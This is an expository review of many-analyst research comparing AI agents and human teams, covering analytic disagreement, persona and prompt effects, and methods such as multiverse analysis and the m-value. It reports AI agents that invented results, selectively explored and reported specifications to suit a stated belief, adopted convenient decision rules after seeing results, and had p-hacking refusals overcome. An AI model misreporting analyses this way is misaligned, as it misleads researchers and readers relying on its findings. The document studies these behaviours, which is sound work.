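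Each agent then read the five reports that the reviewers had rated highest. Among agents that ended up using the same measure, the interquartile range often fell by 80% to 99%. For price impact, four of the five reports used the same measure, and 58 of the 60 agents using the main alternative switched to it. For volume, two reports counted dollars, two counted shares and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. The overall range for volume was still 10.69 points.

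After reading the top reports, some agents switched from counting dollars to counting shares, and others did the reverse. A good report that used one measure did not remove an agent's reason for using the other, so the switching suggests that agents copied whichever report caught their attention, as Gao and Xiao argue. For market efficiency, the top reports increased disagreement. Some used a signed version of the variance ratio, other agents adopted it inconsistently, and the range grew from 2.43 to 5.68 points. The reviewers were AI models, so the five reports may also have reflected the models' own preferences rather than quality.

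### When the question is exact

Much of the disagreement over SPY came from vague questions, which is also what critics said about the red-card study. The experiment in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* fixed the estimand to remove this cause. Four models, two from Anthropic and two from the Chinese Qwen family, each analysed three datasets:

- For the red-card data, they estimated the difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players.
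- For a randomised trial of programmers, they estimated the ratio of completion times with and without AI assistance.
- For American election surveys, they estimated how far watching television news predicts a mismatch between people's declared ideology and their policy positions.

The analysts still chose how to clean the data, which variables to control for and which model to fit. An AI auditor read the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 67% of them. It rejected runs that, for example, invented results or estimated the wrong quantity. Some runs had instructions that favoured one answer, but 23% of runs failed even under the neutral prompt, which asked for rigour and transparency.

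Runs that passed still produced conflicting results. On the television question, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as the number of control variables and how to combine survey years. The p-values on this question varied widely under every set of instructions, so slanted prompts cannot explain all of the variation. Fixing the estimand prevents conflicts like the one between dollars and shares, but the remaining choices can still change the answer.

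A weakness of the audit is that the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. Under neutral instructions, it rejected 5% of its own model's runs, compared with 19% to 29% for the other three models. Sonnet 4.5's analyses may have been better, but an auditor may also be less likely to reject choices it would have made itself.

More detailed instructions can narrow the range much further. When the AI analysts received one human team's written specification for the red-card data and were allowed to depart from it, their estimates clustered around that team's result. The choices the team had left unstated did not change the conclusion.

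AI analysts can disagree even on a routine task with step-by-step instructions. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models from three developers to combine records of government appointments in a Canadian province, identify reappointments, calculate yearly rates and fit a regression. The models made 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompting method and *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Attempts with identical settings sometimes gave different results, even at temperature zero.

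The estimates formed clusters, which Cui and Alexander trace mainly to data preparation. For instance, models sorted tied records differently, and only some kept records with no department name. Teams in the DACA study also diverged mostly during data preparation. Most of the models' attempts found no significant relationship, which matches a human analyst's result, but a few could have led a reader to report one. Some of this variation may be plain error, since some models left out whole files.

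### The immigration data again

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each on the data from the immigration study, where human analysts had disagreed. They compared the results with those of 20 human teams drawn at random from the original 73.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
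|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications reported | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Median similarity between two specifications | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Estimates not significant | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Estimates significantly negative | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Estimates significantly positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Teams or runs using an earlier study's 13 countries | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Teams or runs including Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |

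The similarity score is the number of recorded choices that two specifications share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. A score of 1 means identical choices. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the diversity of the human teams and that Claude Code exceeded it. Codex did match the teams in the number of specifications, but its specifications resembled one another much more than the human ones did. Claude Code fitted three times as many specifications as the human teams, but two of its specifications typically differed about as much as two human ones.

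The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams'. For public attitudes to jobs, unemployment, income differences and pensions, the agents' and teams' estimates had statistically indistinguishable distributions, except for Codex on pensions. Claude Code's estimates for housing and health varied less than the teams'. Both agents' estimates differed from the teams' on a scale that combined several attitudes, perhaps because the agents built it from a more uniform set of questions. Only two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy.

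Agreement between the agents and people is weaker evidence here than it would be on a new question. The agents could search the web while they worked, and the human study was already well known, so the agents may have drawn on its methods or findings.

The agents' choices also differed from the human teams' choices. Claude Code's main specification usually included both the immigrant share of the population and its yearly change, while none of the 342 human specifications used both as main variables. Both agents used fewer combinations of countries than the teams did. A typical Claude Code specification was more similar to a Codex one (similarity 0.55) than to a human one (0.38), even though different companies built the two agents.

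### Do AI analysts choose narrowly or widely?

In the finance experiments, AI agents seemed to try fewer approaches than people, while Claude Code tried far more specifications than people on the immigration data. This is partly because the studies counted differently. The finance agents reported one estimate per hypothesis, so their results show only the method they preferred. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every specification that a run reported, including checks on a preferred analysis. About a third of Claude Code's specifications matched another on every recorded choice, and one group of 18 all matched each other. A run can report 50 specifications without testing any alternative to the decisions they all share.

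The tasks also encouraged different behaviour. The immigration data came with six survey questions and several measures of immigration, and an agent can easily write a loop that tries every pairing. The SPY instructions specified an average yearly change and included an example of a steady decline, which Gao and Xiao admit may have led agents to fit a line. But the wording cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 received the same project materials as the human finance teams, most of which used relative changes.

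Whether an agent can see the data doesn't seem to matter much either. GPT-5.2 left outliers alone, perhaps because it wrote its code from a description. But 85% of Gao and Xiao's agents also did nothing about outliers, even though they could inspect every trade.

O'Donovan (2026), in discussion slides on *AI "Errors"*, asks whether the narrow range of methods comes from the model or the prompt. One test would be to ask the same model for several plausible approaches, or to require it to discuss outliers and sampling frequency before writing code. If the missing methods then appeared, the model would have been able to use them already but had a strong default towards others. O'Donovan also objects to comparing repeated runs of one model with many human teams. Repeated runs are more like one judge passing sentence on different days than a group of judges, so they should vary less than the teams'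 analyses.

AI agents probably vary widely on choices that the task presents to them, such as which outcome to use, but vary little on choices that they settle by default, such as how to estimate a trend or which countries to include. Each experiment covers few tasks and models, and Cui and Alexander warn that a model's behaviour can change with an update.

### What agreement between copies is worth

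Suppose an AI analyst's estimate differs from the average defensible estimate for three independent reasons. One part of the difference, with variance a², comes from habits that all available models share. Another, with variance b², comes from habits peculiar to one model. The rest, with variance w², comes from chance in a single run. If someone averages n runs from each of m models, the variance of the result is

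a² + b²/m + w²/(mn)

Running more copies of one model shrinks only the last term. If a² is zero and b² and w² are both 0.5, averaging 100 runs of one model leaves a variance of 0.505, slightly more than the 0.5 left by averaging one run from each of two models.

The spread among copies of one model reveals only w², and adding other models reveals b² as well. No comparison between models can reveal a², because all of them are off by the same amount. The preference for trend lines may be part of a², since it appeared in models from two developers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reviews evidence that different models also give similar answers to open-ended prompts, and suggests overlapping training data as a cause. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) similarly points out that repeated samples from one model share any systematic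 mistake, so averaging cannot remove it.

Gao and Xiao's volume question shows how misleading a single model can be. When they repeated the first stage of their experiment with 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range fell from 10.7 points to 1.7. Among the Claude agents, that measure had shown a decline. But 40 of the 50 Opus agents had chosen dollars, which showed growth. Someone who ran only Codex or only Opus would have seen most agents agree on a measure and missed that the other model favoured one with the opposite trend.

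Agreement can also mean that the data leave little room for doubt. Claude and Codex agents both put the median decline in the quoted spread at 6.2% a year, and the instructions had defined that measure exactly. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Counting matching answers therefore cannot separate a robust result from a shared habit. A reader also has to know which alternatives the agents tried and whether they all skipped the same one.

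Disagreement is easier to interpret. When valid runs of one model reach opposite conclusions, as the Sonnet agents did on volume, the answer clearly depends on a choice that the question left open. Gao and Xiao therefore advise developers against training this variation away. A model trained to always measure trading volume in dollars would give consistent answers, but the question would still be ambiguous.

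## Can an analyst's beliefs or instructions steer the result?

The AI analysts described so far mostly worked under neutral instructions, and the human teams had little to gain from one answer over another. Other analysts may prefer a particular answer, for instance because a user has hinted at the one they hope for. The spread between defensible analyses helps such an analyst only if the preference affects what it reports. Researchers have tested for this effect in people by comparing their opinions with their results, and in AI agents by writing an opinion or a request into the prompt. Asking AI agents for a supportive result often produced one. Stating only an opinion had a large effect in one AI experiment and little or none in others. The evidence on people is disputed.

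### Researchers' opinions and their results

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* notes that analysts' prior beliefs about the hypothesis were only weakly related to their results in the red-card and immigration studies. But expecting a result is different from wanting it, so Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, compared the immigration teams' estimates with their members' political views. The original study had asked the researchers before the analysis began whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

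| | Pro-immigration | Moderate | Anti-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 31 | 31 | 9 |
| Average estimate | 0.014 | −0.008 | −0.019 |
| Adjusted difference from moderate teams | +0.027 | – | −0.057 |
| Part of that difference predicted from five design choices | +0.014 | – | −0.044 |
| Average score from peer reviewers (standardised) | −0.33 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

A positive estimate means that more immigration goes with more support for social programmes. The simple averages of the estimates from pro- and anti-immigration teams differ by 0.033. The gap grows to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031, when Borjas and Breznau adjust for team size and the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience. They constructed the estimates differently from the original study, so this gap can't be compared with the ±0.037 range reported there. The 0.085 gap equals the distance between the 16th and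 63rd percentiles of their adjusted estimates.

They traced most of the gap to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge the survey questions into one score or analyse them separately
- whether to measure immigration as a stock (the immigrant share of the population) or a flow (net migration)
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for variation between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
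- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each combination, then replaced each model's estimate with its combination's average. This left a gap of 0.058 between the two sides, or 68% of the full gap. When they measured a team's politics by the share of its members on each side, the five choices accounted for 54%. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

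Both percentages are probably too high. If only one side used a particular combination of the five choices, the average for that combination is just that side's result. The calculation then attributes the whole difference to the five choices, even if something else, such as the control variables, caused it.

Borjas and Breznau argue that the original study missed the link between the teams' politics and their results because it put politics and modelling choices into the same regression. If politics affects results through those choices, holding the choices fixed hides the effect, just as comparing only pupils who had learned the same amount would hide whether a course works. But even by their figures, politics was a minor influence. Together with discipline, skill, experience and team size, it explained about 7% of the variance in the estimates.

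Auspurg and Brüderl, the sociologists who had reanalysed the red-card study, then reanalysed this one. Their *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026) reports that the link depends on how the disciplines were coded. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026), a blog post that quotes their comment at length, explains that four teams were each the only team in their category. A regression that gives every category its own average can fit such a team whatever its politics, so the team's results do not influence the estimated effect of politics. Those four teams had supplied 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis. When the disciplines are coded so that these estimates influence the result, the link is no longer statistically significant.

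Each side also ran a large set of specifications. Borjas and Breznau fitted 883 and found a link significant at the 0.10 level in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl fitted 84 and found a significant link in three, which were the original authors' preferred version and two close variants. The two sides got opposite answers from the same data because they disagreed about which specifications to include.

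Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is false and that there is nothing to correct. In *The new rule in economics*, Gelman (2026) thinks the data are simply noisy. He noticed that the original article used a significance star for results at p < 0.10, and that a table in the reply used one at p < 0.20.

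The study gives reason to suspect political bias but does not establish it, because it had only nine anti-immigration teams and the gap depends on how four teams are classified. Its authors called their own analysis exploratory. It is also unclear which result a pro-immigration researcher would want. A reader commenting on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because they think it might reduce support for social programmes.

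An experiment provides clearer evidence that expectations affect people's work. Ferman and Finamor (*There must be an error here!*, 2025) set a coding task for applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. Applicants who made a simple mistake were randomly assigned to get either an expected or an unexpected result. They were 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was unexpected. Analysts who mostly double-check surprising results will leave more errors in the results they expected, even if they never choose an analysis because of the result it gives.

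### AI agents with opposite beliefs

Researchers can't assign people their politics, but they can assign an AI agent a *persona*, a short description of a character to adopt, and keep everything else the same. Miao and colleagues did this for four questions: how immigration affects support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For immigration and coffee, the opposing personas disagreed about the direction of the effect. For social media and gut bacteria, one persona believed in an effect and the other doubted it.

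The anti-immigration persona wanted tougher laws and thought the evidence generally showed that immigration undermines support for welfare. The pro-immigration persona wanted looser laws and thought immigration might increase that support. Miao and colleagues gave both the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously and asked neither for a particular result. Twenty agents per persona worked on each question, using Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each agent fitted ten specifications per round for ten rounds, looking at the results after each round, and then had to choose one of the 100 as its main finding. The comparisons cover the 137 of 160 chosen analyses in which an AI reviewer found no major error.

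On immigration, agents with the pro-immigration persona tended to report positive effects on support for welfare, and agents with the anti-immigration persona tended to report negative ones. Their average estimates of the change in support when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point differed by 0.020, or 2 points. Miao and colleagues put the gap between human teams at 0.028, so the gap between the agents was 72% as large.

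That percentage compares personas with human teams that were classified differently. The personas combined a policy preference with an expectation about the evidence, whereas Miao and colleagues sorted 42 human teams by expectation alone, counting teams that strongly believed the hypothesis as anti-immigration and teams that doubted it as pro-immigration. That belief was only weakly related to the teams' estimates, so the human gap and any percentage calculated from it are uncertain.

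The agents' gap in z-scores was 5.7, compared with a human gap of 0.6. But the agents probably stopped well short of reporting the most favourable results available. Across all the specifications that passed review, the middle 95% of z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9. If they were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 2.1. If one agent reported the highest of 100 independent draws and another reported the lowest of a different 100, their results would be about 5 standard deviations apart, or 10.5 on this scale. The actual gap was just over half that. The comparison is rough because one agent's specifications vary less than independent draws would.

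Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any systematic link between immigration and attitudes. Agents with opposing personas still reported different effects, with a gap of 0.008, 40% as large as the gap on the real data. Because there was no longer a systematic link to find, the agents' choices must have created this gap. It was probably smaller because real immigration figures are related to many other features of a country, so some specifications consistently push the estimate in one direction, while shuffled figures leave only chance patterns to exploit.

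The personas produced gaps in the predicted direction on the other three questions too. On immigration, similar gaps appeared when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the analysis in Codex. They also appeared when every agent had to estimate the effect of the same immigration measure on the same combined score, because the agents still had enough other choices to reach different results.

### Exploring and selecting

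A belief can affect which analyses an agent tries and which one it reports. In the school example, an analyst who doubts the course might never think of leaving out the pupil with the broken leg. Another doubter might try the same analyses as a believer, see the estimate rise from 3 points to 4 when that pupil is left out, and still report the 3-point estimate.

The agents logged every specification, so Miao and colleagues could measure both exploration and selection. They averaged the estimates each side produced in each round. The change in the gap between the two sides' averages from the first round to the tenth measures exploration, and the additional change when the agents chose their final estimates measures selection. Both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

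In the first round, the two sides' results were almost identical, so the agents evidently didn't start with methods that favoured their side. The results diverged as the agents saw them and decided what to try next.

The choice of immigration measure most influenced the direction of the result. With other choices held constant, using a flow measure multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 5.3, while using a stock measure multiplied them by 0.11. Agents with the pro-immigration persona had 2.2 times the odds of using a flow measure. Alizadeh and colleagues, summarising the work of Borjas and Breznau, write that the human teams split similarly: anti-immigration teams tended to use stock measures and pro-immigration teams tended to use flow measures.

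The agents' notes show how a belief can influence the next step. Two agents with opposing personas fitted simple regressions that pooled all the countries, and both found small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded its estimates as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries were distorting its estimates, so it decided to add fixed effects for country and survey year to compare each country with itself over time.

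Either response is defensible, and many statisticians would prefer the second. The bias lies in when the agent raised the objection. Differences between countries are an equally good reason to distrust a positive estimate, but an agent that likes its first result has less reason to consider them. The job applicants who looked harder for mistakes after a surprising result behaved similarly.

The pro-immigration agent's remedy, country fixed effects, did not help its side on average. Other things equal, it made a positive estimate less likely (an odds ratio of 0.75), while pooling all the countries made one more likely (1.4). But an agent doesn't need to know in advance how a choice will affect the estimate if it can see the result and has nine more rounds to try something else.

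### Asking for support

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* tested the effects of both beliefs and requests. Some of its analysts received neutral instructions. Others were told that the hypothesis was probably false, or that it was almost certainly true. Two more groups were told to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis, one more forcefully than the other.

Analysts' beliefs only modestly affected how often they declared the hypothesis supported. For the red-card data and the programming trial, the p-values from sceptical and convinced analysts were hard to distinguish from those of neutral ones. Requests had a much larger effect. The share of "supported" verdicts was higher among analysts given the most forceful request than among sceptical analysts, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 in the programming trial. The auditor rejected over half of the runs in which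 analysts had been asked to find support, which narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

Those figures compare the two extremes, so they overstate the effect of adding a request to a neutral prompt. They also suggest that disagreement among analysts is a poor guide to how easily someone can steer them. On the television question, p-values varied widely under every set of instructions, yet changing the instructions shifted the verdicts least. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* suggests that the size of the shift depends on the strength of the underlying effect in each dataset.

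Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, studied requests to AI agents in 640 sessions built around four null results (findings of no clear effect). Agents could refuse to p-hack, but the researchers could overcome the refusals. Miao and colleagues summarise this study together with *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They report that in both studies, neutral prompts and prompts that merely favoured one direction shifted results only modestly, while explicit prompting could inflate the estimates.

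### Different verdicts from similar estimates

Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their immigration experiment with two other prompts. In one, they began by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher laws. In the other, they asked the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code and Codex each completed 20 runs per prompt.

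| | Neutral | Stated belief | Request for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex runs that supported the hypothesis | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Code estimates significantly negative (average per run) | 18.7% | – | 26.0% |
| Codex estimates significantly negative (average per run) | 23.4% | – | 24.7% |

The stated belief barely changed either agent's average estimate, which was −0.008 standard deviations under the neutral prompt and −0.007 with the belief. Among the human teams, the third with the most anti-immigration views averaged −0.013, and the middle third averaged −0.001.

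The small rise in supportive verdicts could easily be chance, but 20 runs per prompt is too few to rule out a moderate effect. Under Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples, Claude Code's count would have had to rise from 2 to 9 for the difference to be statistically significant.

Alizadeh and colleagues also conclude that the belief reorganised the agents' methods. For example, Claude Code became 37.5 percentage points more likely to include Italy, and Codex 28.3 points more likely to use fixed effects for both country and year, but no individual change was statistically detectable. Across 193 recorded decisions, the changes in one agent were unrelated to those in the other (a correlation of −0.03), and neither agent clearly followed the pattern that Borjas and Breznau described in people. Ordinary variation between two sets of 20 runs might produce similar differences.

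The request raised Claude Code's supportive verdicts from 10% of runs to 90% but had little effect on Codex. Claude Code's estimates barely changed. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the new verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans had a rule stating in advance what would count as support, compared with 8 under the request.

Missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Under the request, 18 of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have supported it. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A better clue is that only 2 of the 20 conclusions written under the request quoted a rule set in advance, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt. Most agents that wrote a rule under the request did not cite it when they reached a verdict.

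In a few runs, the analyst adopted a more convenient rule. In one, the analyst said after seeing the results that 16 of 18 main estimates pointing in the predicted direction counted as support, whether or not they were significant. In another, the analyst had planned to test a combined score, but that test was not significant, so it counted individual results instead. It acknowledged that its conclusion depended on which summary it used.

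Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias enters when agents interpret estimates, not when they produce them. This conclusion depends on treating all of a run's estimates as its result. Claude Code reported about 53 estimates per run on average under the neutral prompt, so it could base a conclusion on a few negative ones without changing the overall distribution much. Miao and colleagues would have classed the same behaviour as selection, because they compared only the one estimate each agent put forward.

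### Why did belief alone matter in only one experiment?

| | Miao and colleagues | *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| Required search | Ten rounds of ten specifications | None | None |
| Beliefs compared | Opposing beliefs | Opposing beliefs and neutral | One belief and neutral |
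| Result compared | One chosen estimate per agent | Verdict and p-value | All estimates, and the verdict |
| Effect of belief alone | Large gap | Modest | None detected |

No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The number of rounds is a strong candidate for explaining the difference. The agents that Miao and colleagues studied produced almost the same results in their first round, whatever their persona. If the experiment had ended there, it would have shown about as little effect of belief as the other two. Agents in the other experiments could also revise their work, but nobody required them to fit 100 specifications and keep a record of which ones suited their side.

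Having to choose one result probably matters too. An agent that reports 50 estimates can leave the reader to weigh them, but an agent that must name a single main finding needs a reason to prefer it, and a stated belief supplies one. Miao and colleagues strengthened that reason by reminding the agents of their perspective at the start of every round and, in the personas, telling them to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, the instructions to convinced analysts also asked for sound practice and openness about the strength of the evidence.

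The studies also made different comparisons. Miao and colleagues compared results under two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared results under one such belief with a neutral condition. If the opposing beliefs shift results equally far from neutral in opposite directions, the first difference is twice the second and easier to detect.

Differences between models may explain some of the rest. The agents with no detectable response to belief ran on the newest models of the three studies. But Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the effect was not limited to one developer's models. The fixed estimand in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* is unlikely to be the main reason, since the gap remained when Miao and colleagues held their own estimand fixed. A direct test would give one model the same belief and vary whether it has one round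 or ten, and whether there is a final choice.

A system that has to support a single answer, and can make a hundred attempts, is in much the same position as the agents with the largest gap. In all of these experiments, though, the preference came from a prompt, where anyone can read it. None tested a preference that a model acquired in training, which would leave no such record.

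## How can the room for choice be measured?

A preference may leave no record, but anyone who has the data can run the other defensible specifications and see where a reported result falls among them. Researchers first did this with lists of choices they wrote by hand. In 2026 two groups used AI agents to do the work, which reduced the cost to about $100 or less per question. In every version, someone has to decide which specifications are defensible.

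### Running every specification on the list

In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers run every defensible specification they can list and report all the results. Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, demonstrated it on a published claim by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius that single women were less religious on their fertile days, while women in relationships were more religious. The pattern was significant in the original studies of 275 women (p = 0.012) and 502 women (p = 0.004).

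Steegen and colleagues began by listing the options at five decision points in preparing the data. Where they could, they took the alternatives from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, to make it likelier that the original researchers would have accepted them. For the smaller study the list had:

- five ways of defining days of high and low fertility
- two ways of estimating when a woman's next period would start
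- three ways of sorting women into single or in a relationship
- three rules about irregular cycles
- two rules about women who were unsure of their dates

These make 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty of them are internally inconsistent, which leaves 120 versions of the dataset. Steegen and colleagues then ran the original test on each version.

Only 7 of the 120 analyses gave a significant result. In the larger study, which allowed a third way of estimating the next period, 88 of 210 analyses did (42%). The share of significant results for the four political outcomes in that study ranged from 8% to 57%.

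The results also show which choices matter. In the larger study, an important choice was how to classify women who had described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". Counting them as in a relationship made the religiosity result non-significant in most specifications. Better wording in the questionnaire would have removed that choice and cut the multiverse from 210 specifications to 70.

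Summing up the whole set in one number is harder. Steegen and colleagues suggest averaging the p-values, which gives 0.24 for the school's four combinations of exclusion and outcome. But the usual 0.05 cut-off doesn't apply to that average. If the course has no effect, a single p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while an average of several tends towards 0.5.

Counting significant results has a similar problem. All 210 specifications use the same women, so a chance pattern in that sample can make many of them significant. The 42% that were significant are therefore weaker evidence of an effect than they seem, even though only 5% would be significant on average if fertility had no effect.

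### Testing the whole curve at once

*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) proposed a test that allows for this overlap. The method starts with specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. It then plots their estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each one shown below. This plot, called a *specification curve*, lets readers see whether, say, all the negative estimates come from one way of measuring the outcome.

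The last step is a joint significance test. For the school, it would work like this:

1. Shuffle the labels that record who took the course, so that any remaining link between the course and the scores is due to chance.
2. Run every specification on the shuffled data and record one summary of the curve, such as the median estimate or the number of significant results.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how often a shuffled curve is at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the joint p-value.

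The shuffled data go through the same overlapping specifications as the real data, so nobody has to estimate how strongly the specifications are correlated.

Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to three findings from two papers. One paper studied discrimination against people with distinctively Black names, and the other claimed that hurricanes with female names kill more people than those with male names. One finding was robust, one was weak, and the hurricane claim was not robust at all.

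One of the ten management papers that Gao and Xiao assessed shows how much the test depends on how a world without the effect is simulated. The paper studied a policy that began on a single date, and all 216 valid specifications gave a positive effect. The AI agents then reran the whole curve at false dates. In an earlier version, many of the comparisons around false dates included the true date, and the p-value was 0.09. After a code review, the agents moved the false dates further from the true one, and the median estimate at the true date stood out from those at the 172 false dates (p = 0.035). A different AI model later rejected the whole procedure because calendar dates are not interchangeable.

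A joint test also cannot detect a bias that all the specifications share, such as one caused by an omitted factor, because shuffling the labels removes that factor's influence along with any real effect.

### Varying only the control variables

*Vibration of effects* is narrower, because the researcher changes only the control variables and keeps the data, the outcome and the type of model fixed. Steegen and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Chirag Patel, Belinda Burford and John Ioannidis as a compelling example. Patel's team estimated how each of 417 measurements from an American health survey was related to the risk of death. They chose 13 control variables that a model could include or leave out, giving 2¹³ = 8,192 models per measurement.

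They then compared the estimates at the 1st and 99th percentiles. For 31% of the measurements, the two estimates pointed in opposite directions. For example, one form of vitamin E was associated with a higher risk of death in some models and a lower risk in others.

Running a model for every combination of the 13 controls is easy to automate because nobody has to defend each model separately, but for the same reason the results need careful interpretation. The 8,192 models include one with no controls, which counts as much as the model with all of them. If an estimate changes sign when a model adjusts for smoking, the adjustment may have removed confounding.

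| Method | What varies | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Multiverse analysis | Mainly how the data are prepared | All the results, and the choices that change them |
| Specification curve | Any defensible choice | The ordered estimates and a joint significance test |
| Vibration of effects | Control variables | The spread of estimates and p-values |

### The m-value

The three older methods describe a whole set of results. The *m-value*, which Miao and colleagues introduced, describes one reported result by its place in that set. It is the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of a defensible analysis drawn at random, then

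m = 2 · min{ Pr[T ≤ t₀], Pr[T ≥ t₀] }

An m-value measures how extreme a reported result is among the results of other analyses that someone could have run on the same data, whereas a p-value considers other data that could have turned up under the same analysis. The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of analyses with results at or below the reported one and the share with results at or above it. The smaller share is doubled because a result can be extreme in either direction.

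Suppose 20 defensible specifications of one dataset give these invented z-scores:

−1.1, −0.6, −0.3, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6

| Reported z | p-value | At or below | At or above | m-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.009 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.1 |
| 2.3 | 0.021 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1.0 |
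| −1.1 | 0.27 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.1 |

In the bottom row, the analyst reports a z-score of −1.1, which is not significant, and the p-value would not raise suspicion. But every other specification gave a higher result, so the m-value is as low as it is for the analyst who reported 2.6. The measure can therefore flag someone who picked an analysis to dismiss an effect as well as someone who picked one to find it.

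Twenty specifications are too few for a strict test, because no result can have an m-value below 0.1. An m-value of 0.05 requires at least 40 specifications.

If analysts choose at random from the defensible set, their m-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% will fall below 0.05 even when no one has searched for a high result. If an analyst reports the highest of 100 independent draws, the m-value will almost always be below 0.05, but with only ten draws it usually will not, so a small search will usually go undetected.

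A result with a low m-value can still be right. If 19 of 20 analysts ignore the similarity between pupils in the same class, the twentieth may do the best analysis and get the most unusual result. Most analysts may also share a mistake, in which case a wrong result can have a high m-value.

### Sampling the analyses with AI agents

Calculating an m-value requires a large collection of defensible analyses, which Miao and colleagues generate with a method they call *Agentic Bootstrap*. For the immigration question, they used the agents with opposing beliefs, so that the collection would include analyses an unprompted agent might never try, and added 20 neutral agents. The 60 agents logged more than 6,000 specifications. AI reviewers then criticised and revised each one and discarded those with a major error, which left 4,392. The collection cost about $100 and can be reused for any reported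 result on the same question.

Of the remaining specifications, 71% gave estimates below zero. The central 95% of z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so an analyst could have reported a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The central 95% of estimates spanned 0.040, about 2.8 times the average width of a single analysis's confidence interval (0.014). If the finance teams' estimates were normally distributed, the same ratio for them would be only about 0.74.

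Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications that 42 human teams had reported. If these specifications were typical of the collection, 5% would have m-values below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting, but there are at least three reasons to be cautious about that interpretation. The human teams reported about 21 specifications each and became coauthors whatever they found, so few of these results were a single headline result chosen from many. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents never used, and its results can look extreme even if nobody chose the model for them. AI reviewers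 had also corrected the agents' standard errors where necessary, but not the human teams'. A standard error that is too small inflates the z-score and can push a result into the tail even if nobody selected it.

The m-values did not depend much on the model that produced the collection. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection with GPT-5.4 in Codex, the human results fell in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93). The two versions agreed on whether an m-value was below 0.05 in 93% of cases, but two unrelated methods that each flagged 13.5% of results would agree about 77% of the time.

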